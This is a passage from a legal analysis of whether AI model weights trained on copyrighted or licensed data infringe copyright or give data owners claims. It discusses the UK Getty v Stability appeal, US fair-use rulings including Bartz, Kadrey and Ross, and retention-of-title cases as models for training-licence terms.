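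As with Llama and its novels, an average cannot rule out that the model kept a particular work. LAION-5B lists 5.85 billion images, so an average one takes up about 38 kilobytes. The file could still hold about 90,000 of them if it held nothing else, though that is less than 1 per cent of the 12.3 million Getty items that Stability admitted were in one part of the dataset. The expert witnesses agreed (paragraph 558) that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on. They thought the main cause was probably duplicates in the training data.

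Getty did not allege that the model had memorised any of its pictures. The judge noted in paragraph 559 that there was no evidence of this, and found in paragraph 600 that the finished weights had never contained or stored a copy. Wyczik contrasts this finding with the Munich judgment, but the disputes differed. OpenAI contested whether its weights contained the lyrics, whereas Getty conceded that Stability's weights did not contain its photographs. An English court could still find a copy in the weights if a photographer proved that a model had memorised her picture. Such proof would have helped Getty only with the pictures it could extract from the model, and it wanted a ruling that covered millions.

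Some versions of Stable Diffusion did add distorted copies of Getty's watermark to new images. The watermark is a grey banner with Getty's name, which Getty puts across every picture on its website until a customer pays. This fits what the experts said about duplicates, since the banner is much the same on millions of otherwise different pictures. Getty won part of its trade mark claim because of these watermarks, though the judge called her findings on that claim "historic and extremely limited in scope".

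### Whether an infringing copy must be a copy

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip had held a copy of Sony's data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the chip was an infringing copy during that time. Getty quoted his statement that an article infringes "because of the manner in which it is made" and that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Getty argued that the weights, like the chip, did not need to keep a copy to infringe.

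Smith read *Sony v Ball* differently. The chip was an infringing copy only while it held Sony's data, whereas the weights had never held Getty's photographs. In her view, "copy" in "infringing copy" has the same meaning as in section 17, so an article qualifies only if it has contained a copy at some point. That is probably the better reading of the case, because Laddie also said the chip was an infringing article only "for a short time". On that reading, a model that memorised a photograph halfway through training and then lost it would no longer be an infringing copy when imported.

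Her ruling also depended on what counts as making a file. Getty argued that Stability made the weights by training them, which repeatedly exposed them to copies of Getty's photographs. The judge held in paragraph 601 that the relevant act is producing the record that enters the country, not the process that created the information in it. On this view, Stability made the article when it recorded the finished weights, and that step did not copy any photographs.

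Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, warned that developers could do all their infringing copying abroad and bring the results into Britain. Smith answered that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant to cover it. This reasoning is circular, because if Parliament wanted to stop people from avoiding British copyright by working abroad, that purpose is a reason to read "infringing copy" broadly.

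### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because, she wrote, reasonable lawyers might disagree about the statute and no court had considered the issue before. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty would present its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Popple and Acton thought the hearing might be at the end of that year and the decision perhaps in January 2027.

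Getty's main ground is that Parliament's definition of "infringing copy" in section 27 refers to how an article is made but not to what it contains. It says the judge added a requirement of her own and was wrong to assess the finished weights without considering their development. It also calls her reasoning about "making" circular.

Stability had told the High Court that Getty's interpretation was "exorbitant", since the training took place in the United States and the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work". The foreign location is a weak argument by itself, because section 27(3) is meant for articles made abroad. Stability's objection to the interpretation's breadth is much stronger. Popple and Acton note that the interpretation might cover any article whose production benefited from an infringing work at any stage.

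Suppose a carpenter abroad prints out a pirated manual and follows it to build a chair. If it is enough that making an article involved an infringing copy, a shop that knowingly imports the chair is importing an infringing copy of the manual. Parliament can hardly have intended that. (Stability offered the High Court various comparisons of its own, and the judge found none of them any real help.)

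Getty could answer that the carpenter's printout does not change the wood, whereas each batch of copied photographs changes the numbers that make up the weights. Both sides agreed at trial that training requires this repeated exposure. A court could therefore limit Getty's rule to infringing copies that act directly on the article. This would exclude the chair, but the word "copy" would still have to cover something that may resemble none of the works it supposedly copies. The High Court's reading avoids this problem and is more likely to survive, although the definition's wording gives Getty a respectable argument.

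Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI* explains that if Getty wins on this point, the court would then have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in Britain would have infringed. Its answer could guide later cases about training that takes place in Britain. The appeal will not settle whether weights that have memorised a work contain a copy of it.

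### How it was made or what it contains

Getty's argument resembles Judge Ruggles's reasoning in the whisky case, since Getty wants to have to prove only that its photographs were used in training. The High Court's approach is closer to the Munich court's, because it requires rightsholders to show that the finished weights contain some of their work. Getty's rule would give every photographer in the training set a claim, while the High Court's would limit claims to photographers whose pictures the model had memorised.

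Getty would gain less than the original owner did in *Silsbury*. It would not own the weights, but it would have a control claim against people who imported them or used them in business. A court would not compare values, as Justice Cooley did with the hoops, so one photograph among billions could be enough for a claim. The court might then award money rather than ban the whole model.

Each claimant would also have to prove that they owned the copyright. Getty said more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors had licensed pictures to it exclusively. The judge refused Getty's request to find how many of its works Stability had used, partly because checking the rights in each one was impractical.

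Two sample photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane show how hard it can be to prove copyright ownership. Getty's personnel records named a company that had supposedly employed the photographer since 1998, but that company did not exist until 2006. The judge held that Getty had not proved it owned the copyright. Few photographers could afford to bring such a claim alone. Getty had reportedly spent about £7 million on the case, according to Slaughter and May, and Popple and Acton add that it must pay 69.4 per cent of Stability's costs, starting with almost £4.4 million.

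### Training abroad and selling in Britain

If a developer trains its models abroad, its liability depends on how it supplies them to British customers and on what the weights contain. The table compares the two readings of the Act and assumes that the person responsible has the required knowledge and that making the model in Britain would have infringed.

| How British businesses use the model | High Court's reading | Getty's reading |
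|---|---|---|
| They download weights that contain no copy of the work | No secondary infringement | Secondary infringement |
| They download weights that have memorised the work | Probably secondary infringement | Secondary infringement |
| They use a service on servers abroad | No secondary infringement | No secondary infringement |

A win for Getty would matter a lot to the first group. Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, writes that businesses in the UK might be unable to possess, sell or distribute models trained without permission or another lawful excuse under UK law. American fair use would not be such an excuse. Section 27(3) applies UK law as if the model had been made in the UK, so a model that Judge Alsup would consider lawful in California could still be an infringing copy in London.

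A company that downloaded the weights would be liable only if it knew or had reason to believe that they infringed copyright, so an innocent company would be safer than the timber buyer in *Woodenware*. A developer could seldom plead ignorance. In June 2022, before the public release of Stable Diffusion, Stability's staff discussed the need to remove watermarks from the dataset, and in one message someone predicted "a ton of noise" over the use of copyrighted data. The judge concluded that Stability knew the training data had been taken from the internet without the copyright owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark.

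People in Britain could also use Stable Diffusion through DreamStudio, a website on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that this involved no import, since the weights never left those servers. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that a finding of infringement would therefore have left Stability free to supply the online version. Such a finding would mainly burden developers that publish their weights and British firms that want to run a model on their own computers. Okoń makes a similar objection to the Munich approach.

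Stability was still liable for trade mark infringement when it hosted the model abroad. Some of the infringing images came from versions of Stable Diffusion that customers used through DreamStudio or a similar online service.

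## The American copyright suits: derivative works, fair use and pirated sources

Under American copyright law, a translation, an abridgement or a film of a novel is a derivative work, and only the novel's copyright owner may make one or let others do so. If someone makes one without permission, section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies them copyright in any part that uses the novel unlawfully.

### A sequel without permission

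Timothy Anderson, a lawyer, lost a case over the film *Rocky IV* partly because of that rule. In June 1982, after seeing *Rocky III*, he wrote a 31-page outline for a sequel about a boxing match between East and West. He listed Sylvester Stallone, who had created the characters, as co-author. Anderson said MGM's president told him he would make a lot of money if the outline was used. Anderson sued after *Rocky IV*, in which Rocky fights a Soviet boxer in Moscow, came out in 1985.

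In *Anderson v. Stallone* (C.D. Cal. 1989), Judge William Keller held that copyright protected the Rocky characters and that Anderson had taken them "lock, stock, and barrel" in his outline. The whole outline was therefore an unauthorised derivative work, and Anderson had no copyright even in the parts he had made up. As a second reason for dismissing the copyright claim, Keller held that the film did not resemble the outline closely enough.

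Anderson had relied on a congressional report on section 103(a) that gives two examples. A person who translates a novel without permission gets no copyright in the translation, but the editor of a poetry anthology keeps the copyright in the collection even if one poem was unauthorised. Keller found the report muddled. He concluded that an adaptation usually uses the original throughout, whereas one unlawful poem is easy to separate from the rest of an anthology. A model trained by unlawfully copying a novel would fit neither example well, because it draws on far more works than any anthology but nobody can remove a single work from it.

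The rule is harsher than the accession cases because Anderson's honesty did not help him, though he had hidden nothing and had credited Stallone. Nor did Keller compare the value of Anderson's work with the value of the characters. The rule is milder in that Anderson lost only the power to stop Stallone from using Anderson's additions. Stallone did not come to own them, whereas the owner of the corn in *Silsbury* could come to own the whisky.

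That penalty would matter little to an AI developer, because weights probably have no copyright to lose and developers control them through secrecy and contracts. Section 103(a) also would not give the author of a copied novel any share in the model.

Keller's rulings on Anderson's other claims matter more to people whose data went into a model. He dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. A novelist who sued in California over training would face the same obstacle, so she probably couldn't use the claim that helped the Canavan families in Florida. A breach of confidence claim can survive because it requires a confidential relationship, but Anderson brought his too late. His contract claims went ahead. People who supply data in confidence or under an agreement may therefore have claims that an author of a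 published book lacks.

### Calling the model a derivative work

Several early suits against AI companies alleged that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Richard Kadrey and other authors argued that Meta's Llama models could not function without the expression taken from their books, much as Justice Mosk had argued that the cell line would not have existed without John Moore. Judge Vince Chhabria called the claim that the models were derivative works "nonsensical" and dismissed it in November 2023.

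Lemley and Cooper explain why claims that a model is a derivative work usually fail. Courts treat something as a derivative work only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, which is also the test for an ordinary copy. Anderson's outline met that test because it contained Stallone's characters. A model does not meet it merely because its training required a novel or its developer profited from one.

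Artists led by the illustrator Sarah Andersen made a similar claim about Stable Diffusion, and Judge William Orrick dismissed it in 2023. They filed a fuller complaint, and in 2024 he let their copyright claims proceed, including the theory that the model itself contains protected parts of their pictures. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the decision did not establish what was in the weights.

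Other plaintiffs have tried to extend the argument from models to their outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a court dismissed the claim that everything a model writes is a derivative work of the books it trained on. In May 2026, a New York judge rejected the same reasoning in *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, a case against the company behind the song generator Udio. If these claims had succeeded, every author in the training data could have objected to every output of the model, even those unrelated to the author's work.

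A better precedent for authors is *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), which Lemley and Cooper discuss. Micro Star sold new levels for another company's video game. Its files contained none of the game's pictures, only instructions that made the game display them in new arrangements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, still held that the files infringed. An author could argue that weights are instructions too. The argument is strong for *Harry Potter*, because Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the text without the book, whereas Micro Star's files were useless without the original game. It would help Kadrey little, because the same model can't reproduce his novel.

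### When the weights contain a copy

An author can avoid the problems with a derivative-work claim by arguing that the weights contain an ordinary copy. In its May 2025 report, the Copyright Office said that whether they do depends on the model having memorised a substantial amount of protected expression. If it has, copying the weights may also infringe. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case for treating whatever the weights contain as a fixed copy. As of 2026, no American court had ruled on the question.

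The Copyright Act defines a copy as a physical object in which a work is fixed, meaning stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment, with a machine if necessary. Read literally, the definition covers only copies made with the author's authority, so a pirated book would not be a copy. Courts have ignored this flaw, but it is one reason Lemley and Cooper rely on comparisons with older technology instead of the exact wording.

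Microsoft Word contains every letter needed to produce *Hamlet*, but nobody would call it a copy of the play, because a user who wants *Hamlet* has to type it. Language models are more like video games. The pictures on the screen differ each time someone plays, yet courts have treated the games as fixed because many of the same sights and sounds recur. An appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about a garden in Chicago, which it considered too changeable to be fixed. Lemley and Cooper think that decision went too far, since gardeners work from plans.

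Lemley and Cooper conclude that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. By that test, Llama contains a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. The difficult cases are books that can be extracted only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. They think a model holds the ingredients of such a book but not the book itself.

Lemley and Cooper find it hard to say that a passage was stored in a model's file if the model reproduces it once in a thousand attempts. Nobody would say that the other 999 answers were stored there, because a model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe.

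They also see the weakness in this argument. The passage might have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the other answers had a probability of one in a hundred million. The passage would then be 100,000 times as likely as any other answer, and software that looks for the most probable sequence could return it every time. Whether the text is easy to extract would therefore depend partly on how someone runs the model.

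Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, had set a lower threshold. They compared a model to a jukebox that plays a song only some of the time, and required a probability high enough to rule out coincidence. On that approach, much of *The Da Vinci Code* might count as copied in Llama 3.1 70B, even though the model would rarely output most of it. Lemley and Cooper accept that a low probability can prove memorisation, but doubt that it proves a copy in the legal sense.

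Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, do not treat extraction as proof of a copy. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program has to infer the picture from indirect signals. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction needs no second program to supply the content, because the model generates the text itself. Lemley and Cooper have the better argument when researchers have checked that neither the prompt nor the predictability of ordinary English could account for the result.

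Under the test Lemley and Cooper propose, a model that seemed lawful could turn out to contain an infringing copy if researchers find an easier way to extract a book, even though the model's weights haven't changed. They call this result unsatisfying and would prefer a law that focused on what users actually receive. They suggest that courts could excuse a copy that is too hard to extract as trivial, as courts have done with artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film. That would be a new use of the doctrine on trivial copying, and they cite an empirical study which found that such defences usually fail.

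### Two judges in San Francisco

Even if the weights contain a copy, fair use may excuse it. A court considers the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, a use is transformative if it gives the material a new purpose or character. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in June 2025, and both found that training was fair use.

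In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the authors' books. According to passages in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), he still considered the training "exceedingly transformative" because its purpose was to generate new text. He reasoned that any "copies within the LLM or otherwise" that training reasonably required served the same purpose. The Munich court took nearly the opposite view when it held that the mining exception did not cover lyrics left in the weights after training.

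An author could answer that training does not require a model to memorise whole novels. OpenAI told the Munich court that recitation was a bug. But Lemley and Cooper doubt that developers can eliminate memorisation, so a judge might decide that useful training necessarily causes some of it. They also expect much of the reasoning about training copies to apply to copies in a finished model. One difference is that a developer sells the use of the model but not of the dataset. A commercial purpose has counted more heavily against fair use since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*.

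The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if it had. They also argued that models would harm the market for their books by producing a flood of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition for established authors.

Chhabria rejected that comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought that a company that used books to produce endless competing ones could badly damage the market for the originals, even if the new books copied no one's sentences. The Copyright Office had proposed a version of this theory, called market dilution, the month before. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that dilution was hurting their sales.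 Since the result did not depend on Chhabria's remarks on dilution, other judges are free to disregard them.

Dilution would help authors whose books a model has not memorised. Kadrey would need to show only that machine-written fantasy novels were taking his readers, not that Llama could reproduce *Sandman Slim*. But he would have trouble showing that Meta's use of his own book had caused the loss, because Llama could probably have produced just as many competing novels without it. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual rights are poorly suited to address.

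Lemley and Cooper go further and say that existing cases reject the theory. They cite a 2000 case in which a company copied Sony's software to build a program that played PlayStation games on computers. The Ninth Circuit treated the company as a legitimate competitor, even though Sony might lose sales. The precedent is useful to developers, but it involved one rival product, not a system that can write new novels for almost nothing. The law professor Christopher Yoo takes a position between the two judges in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). He argues that a court should not decide market harm merely by asking whether the outputs infringe, or whether training caused some loss of demand.

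Authors can also lose the fees that developers might have paid for permission to train on their work. Both San Francisco judges refused to count that loss. Counting it would mean that every unlicensed use harmed the market for licences, so the defendant would always lose on this factor. A few months earlier, a judge in Delaware had been more receptive to counting it.

### A search engine trained on headnotes

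That case concerned Ross Intelligence, which built a search engine for lawyers that competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judgment, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

Ross hired another firm to prepare about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, each labelled on a scale from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross used the memos to train its program to match questions with passages. Lawyers who used the finished product saw only passages from judgments, which are not protected by copyright.

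In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes it as the first American ruling to decide how fair use applies to AI training data. In 2023 Bibas had largely refused to decide the case without a trial, and the law firm FKKS calls his change of position abrupt. In assessing market harm, he considered the effect on Westlaw and on a potential market for AI training data.

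Ross appealed, and the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). It was the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright because editors had to choose what to include and how to word it.

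Ross argued that it used the headnotes only to train a program and never showed them to customers. The court regarded training as an intermediate step towards a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial…* (2026) quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". There was also unusually direct evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross had run advertisements comparing the two products, its executives hoped customers would switch, and some law firms did.

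The court noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it found existing passages and wrote nothing new. That distinction should help companies like Anthropic, whose models can write a story or a computer program for someone who has no interest in the books they trained on. It helps less when a chatbot serves the same purpose as a source it trained on. A newspaper could argue that a reader who gets news from a chatbot resembles a law firm that leaves Westlaw for Ross.

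Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, clearly hopes courts will see the resemblance, given the title of his article, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects mainly to an earlier step in the reasoning, contending that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection has some force for a headnote that closely follows a judge's language, but it would rarely help a company that had copied novels. The decision binds federal trial courts in only a few eastern states, including Delaware, and not those in California or New York.

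Thomson Reuters did not have to show that its headnotes were in Ross's trained program, because the unlawful copying took place while Ross was preparing the training material. An American rightsholder can therefore have a claim for money even if none of her work remains in the weights. Ross had already gone out of business, so the appeal did not decide who could use the trained program.

### Pirated books

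Alsup ruled that training was fair use, but Anthropic still faced a trial over its pirated books because he treated the permanent library as a separate use with its own purpose. He ruled that scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company then destroyed. He found no comparable justification for the pirated files.

Under American law, owners of registered copyrights can seek damages without proving their losses. They can ask for at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works in Anthropic's settlement, damages could have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum. None of these figures depends on how much a book contributed to a model or what the weights are worth.

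Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files but not the models. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view that training was fair use, or his assumption that the models contained compressed copies.

Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Alsup had considered Anthropic's downloads separately from its training, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, and found that they were fair use too. Meta therefore won on the downloads, whereas Anthropic, which had obtained books in a similar way, agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Chhabria's decision did not cover a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated files to other downloaders.

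Chhabria treated the download and the training as a single use, which helped Meta but could hurt another developer. When a court treats them separately, as Alsup did, the developer pays for the piracy and the finding that training was fair use stands. When a court treats them as one use, it could hold that serious piracy makes the whole use unfair, including the training. Authors would then have a stronger argument for controlling the weights.

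### The cases against OpenAI

The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling copyright suits against OpenAI, including one by the *New York Times*. In 2025 he refused to dismiss claims that some of the models' outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. Alsup had no such claims before him, so Stein may have to consider text reproduced in the models' outputs as well as the copying done before training.

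The parties were still disputing fair use before the judge at the end of October 2026. Sag, who is not a party, submitted a brief on 29 October, and most of its arguments favour OpenAI. He argues that training is highly transformative and that a court should judge this by what the models produce under realistic conditions. On that view, an article that only a determined researcher could extract would matter little, even if the weights held all of it. The Munich judges, by contrast, were willing to find that a copy existed even where retrieving it took special knowledge.

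Sag also opposes treating pirated sources as a separate use. He would consider them under market harm, where he accepts that lawful access may sometimes matter. He denies that existing deals between publishers and AI companies prove there is a general market for training licences, since a developer may be paying for access to an archive or to avoid a lawsuit. He also argues that licensing everything on the internet is impossible. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI could have found and paid every blogger whose posts it used, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could have made a deal with a large newspaper that has a licensing department.

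Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the reasoning in *Ross* almost immediately in the pending AI cases. Stein does not have to follow that reasoning. If he finds that OpenAI's use was unfair, he may have to address the *Times*'s request for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its work, an issue the *Bartz* settlement avoided.

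## Resin in chipboard and the terms of AI licences

A copyright owner who licenses her work before training can ask the developer to agree that she has some claim over the weights, whereas one who sues afterwards has to persuade a court that she has one. Suppliers of resin, leather and yarn tried something similar in the 1970s and 1980s, when they sold on credit to manufacturers that might become insolvent before paying. They relied on retention-of-title clauses, contract terms under which the supplier owns the goods until the buyer has paid for them.

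An ordinary unpaid supplier gets little when a customer goes bankrupt, because banks with security, employees and the tax authorities are paid first. A reservation of title clause lets the supplier keep ownership of the goods until the customer pays. In 1976 an English court let a supplier of aluminium foil use such a clause to recover money from the foil's resale. According to *Reservation of Title* (1985), one barrister complained that the clauses then spread like a "dreadful weed". They worked well for goods still unused in the buyer's warehouse, but suppliers had much less success in claiming products the buyer had made from those goods.

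### Two days' supply of resin

For about four years, Borden was the main resin supplier to Scottish Timber Products, a chipboard maker. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Borden (U.K.) Ltd v Scottish Timber Products Ltd* (1979), the factory could store at most two days' supply, so Borden knew that its customer would use each delivery long before paying for it. The factory mixed the resin irreversibly into a glue, blended the glue with wood chips and pressed the mixture into boards.

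In September 1977 the customer's lenders appointed a receiver to take over its business. Borden claimed £318,321.27 for resin delivered since June. Under its terms, Borden owned each delivery of resin until the customer had paid for that delivery and all others, but the terms did not mention chipboard. The trial judge refused to make Borden a part-owner of the chipboard, and Borden did not appeal on that point. But the judge let Borden trace its resin into the boards and the money from their sale, and recover up to the price of the resin.

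The Court of Appeal took away that right as well. Lord Justice Bridge held that the resin ceased to exist when the factory used it, so Borden had nothing left to own. Conaglen's *"Retaining" Title to Mixtures and Manufactured Goods* recounts that Bridge asked Borden's barrister whether a seller of cattle cake on these terms could claim a share of the cow that ate it. The barrister conceded that the seller could not.

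Bridge also doubted that a court could work out how much of a board's value came from the resin. Lord Justice Templeman thought the court would have to "trace the untraceable and calculate the incalculable". Data attribution researchers face a similar difficulty with training data. Bridge's main reason applies to most of a training set, but not to a memorised novel such as *Harry Potter*.

Borden also had no registered charge over the chipboard. A charge is a creditor's right to be paid out of the debtor's property, and any right Borden had over the chipboard would have been one. Companies had to register their charges so that other lenders could find out about them, and an unregistered charge was void against the liquidator and other creditors.

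### Handbags, yarn and engines

Other suppliers wrote wider clauses. In *Re Peachdart* (1983), a leather supplier's terms also covered goods made from its leather and the proceeds of their sale. Mr Justice Vinelott held that the buyer became the owner of each piece of leather no later than when it started making a handbag from it. The supplier therefore had only a charge over the handbags, which it too had failed to register.

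In *Clough Mill Ltd v Martin* (1984), a spinner supplied yarn to a fabric manufacturer. The manufacturer went into receivership with 375 kilograms of yarn it had neither used nor paid for. The receiver refused to return the yarn and allowed the factory to use it. The spinner sued him and won in the Court of Appeal. Its retention-of-title clause did not create a charge over the yarn, because a company can only grant a charge over its own property, and the manufacturer had never owned the yarn.

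Under the last sentence of the same clause, the spinner would also own any goods made from the yarn until the manufacturer paid. The judges did not have to rule on finished fabric, but they discussed it. Lords Justices Robert Goff and Oliver saw no reason in principle why a supplier and a manufacturer could not agree that new goods would belong to the supplier from the moment they existed, but they doubted that these two companies had meant that. On that reading, if the contract ended, the spinner would have owned the fabric outright, including the value added by the manufacturer's work and by materials from other suppliers, who might have similar clauses. The judges concluded that the last sentence created a charge.

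Conaglen objects that courts should give effect to what the parties wrote. If the contract makes the supplier the owner of the new goods from the start, the manufacturer never owns them and so cannot grant a charge over them. Where several suppliers have such clauses, he would make them co-owners in proportion to their contributions and leave the manufacturer with no share. This is consistent but hard on the manufacturer's other creditors, who paid for much of the work and could not have found the suppliers' rights in any register.

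He would also give a supplier like Borden a share of the product even if its contract had no clause about products. His best precedent is a New Zealand case, *Good v. Bruce* (1917), in which farmers who had supplied butterfat to a dairy became co-owners of its butter, though he finds the court's reasoning thin. The present English rules can produce odd results. In *Glencore*, Moore-Bick gave suppliers a share of a new blend because someone had mixed their oil wrongfully. Borden got no share of the chipboard, having allowed its customer to use the resin. A data owner who permits training may likewise have a weaker property claim than one who never did, unless her contract makes up for it.

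A seller of diesel engines did better in *Hendy Lennox v Grahame Puttick* (1984). The buyer had mounted them in generator sets, but Mr Justice Staughton held that the seller still owned the engines, since each had a serial number and a mechanic could unbolt it within several hours. The seller could not claim the money from generators the buyer had already sold, because its clause gave it no right to the proceeds.

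Some AI systems have parts that engineers can remove without retraining the main model. A developer can train an adapter, a small extra file of weights, on one hospital's records while leaving the main model's weights unchanged. The developer can also put the records in a separate database that the model searches when it answers. Records used to train an adapter are as hard to remove from it as resin is from chipboard, but the hospital can ask the developer to delete the whole adapter. A data owner who wants a clean separation later should therefore negotiate how the developer builds the system as well as who owns it.

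### Naming the supplier as the maker

The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Debt Collection* (1989) similarly concluded from these cases that a supplier who wants rights in a manufactured product must stipulate for them, and that courts will usually treat those rights as a charge that needs registration. At that time, French law let a supplier recover goods from a bankrupt buyer only if they were still identifiable and the buyer had not transformed them or built them into something else. Under Article 9 of the American Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who "retains" ownership of delivered goods has only a security interest. The seller makes it effective against third parties by filing a public notice, which lasts five years unless renewed.

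The Law Reform Commission found West Germany more willing to accept wide clauses. Section 950 of the German Civil Code gives ownership of a new thing to its maker, so German suppliers use a processing clause, under which the factory works on the supplier's behalf and the supplier counts as the maker. With such a clause, Borden could have claimed the chipboard as its own. But a supplier of wood chips might have had the same clause, so suppliers also need to provide for shares in the product.

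A publisher could try to be treated as the maker of a model by having the developer agree to train it on the publisher's behalf. Even if a German court applied section 950 to weights by analogy, a developer would have no good commercial reason to let one publisher count as the maker of a model trained on half a million books.

### If a developer fails before it pays

Suppose a publisher licenses its books to a developer for $10 million. The developer pays $4 million, trains a model worth $5 billion and then goes bankrupt. A term under which the publisher keeps all rights in its books would not give it a claim to the weights, just as Borden's clause did not give it a claim to the chipboard made with its resin.

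Suppose the contract also makes the publisher the owner of the weights until it receives the last $6 million. On the reasoning in *Clough Mill*, an English court would probably treat the term as a charge, because it would hardly believe that the two companies meant to transfer a $5 billion model over a $6 million debt. If the publisher had registered the charge, it could recover its $6 million from the sale of the weights before the unsecured creditors got anything. If it hadn't, it would rank as an unsecured creditor itself.

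With a charge, unlike the old property claims, the publisher doesn't have to prove that any of its books survive in the weights, or how much they contributed, because the developer grants the right over a file that it controls. But a charge secures a money claim, so it ends when the developer pays and gives the publisher no lasting say over the model.

### When a training licence ends

A publisher that wants such a say needs the developer to promise what will happen to the weights when the licence runs out. The table lists four terms the publisher might ask for.

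| Term | Effect on the existing model | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the dataset | None | The model keeps whatever it has memorised |
| Do no further training on the books | None | The developer might train a new model on the old model's answers |
| Retire the model | Customers can no longer use it | The developer may keep the file unless it must also delete it |
| Do not transfer the weights | The developer cannot sell or publish them | People who already have copies have promised nothing |

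A promise to delete the dataset is the easiest for a developer to keep, but the least useful to a publisher worried about the model. A ban on further training is more useful but needs careful wording, because a developer could build its next model without reopening the publisher's files, either by starting from the old weights or by training on text the old model wrote. A publisher that objects to this would need to define training to include building models from the earlier model or its output.

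If the licence is silent about the weights, Justice Cooley's reasoning in *Wetherbee* gives the developer a good argument for keeping them. A memorised novel is different, because a court that followed the Munich judges would find a copy of it in the weights. The publisher could then argue that the developer needs permission each time it copies the model, and that a three-year training licence did not allow it to keep the novel for longer.

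The promise to retire the model is the strongest of the four terms. It gives the publisher a control claim without requiring it to own anything or prove that the model memorised its books. It is also expensive for the developer. If training cost $200 million and a thousand publishers had licences ending on different dates, any one of them could force the developer to withdraw the model or pay whatever the publisher asked for a renewal. Developers will probably insist on keeping models trained during the licence, or at least keeping them until a replacement is ready.

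Publishers cannot see what happens inside a developer's data centres, so they will have trouble checking whether it has kept these promises and need a right to inspect its training records. They also need to plan for insolvency, since a company that buys the weights from a bankrupt developer has not promised the publisher anything. A registered charge over the weights would help with unpaid fees, and copyright would help if the model had memorised the books. Otherwise, the publisher might have only a claim for damages against the bankrupt developer.

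### The bank's fraud records

Suppliers wrote the terms in the resin and yarn cases, but in AI services the developer usually writes them, even when the customer supplies valuable data. McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts for companies such as IBM and Accenture, argues that these terms now serve the same function as intellectual property rights.

Several terms of an AI licence combine to let the provider keep everything the model learns without claiming to own the weights. The customer buys a service, so it gets no interest in the system behind it. It may own the "output", which means only the answers it receives. The provider reserves every right it has not expressly granted and owns any improvements to the service, no matter whose data led to them. The customer may not reverse-engineer the model or use its answers to train a competing one. McCabe calls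 the result a "contractual derivative".

McCabe gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud detection system. The provider trains it further on the bank's transactions, records of past frauds and staff corrections, and the system becomes much more accurate. Under the contract, all improvements belong to the provider. When the contract ends, the provider sells the improved system to the bank's competitors. The bank is in a worse position than Borden because it signed the product away, whereas Borden only failed to secure it.

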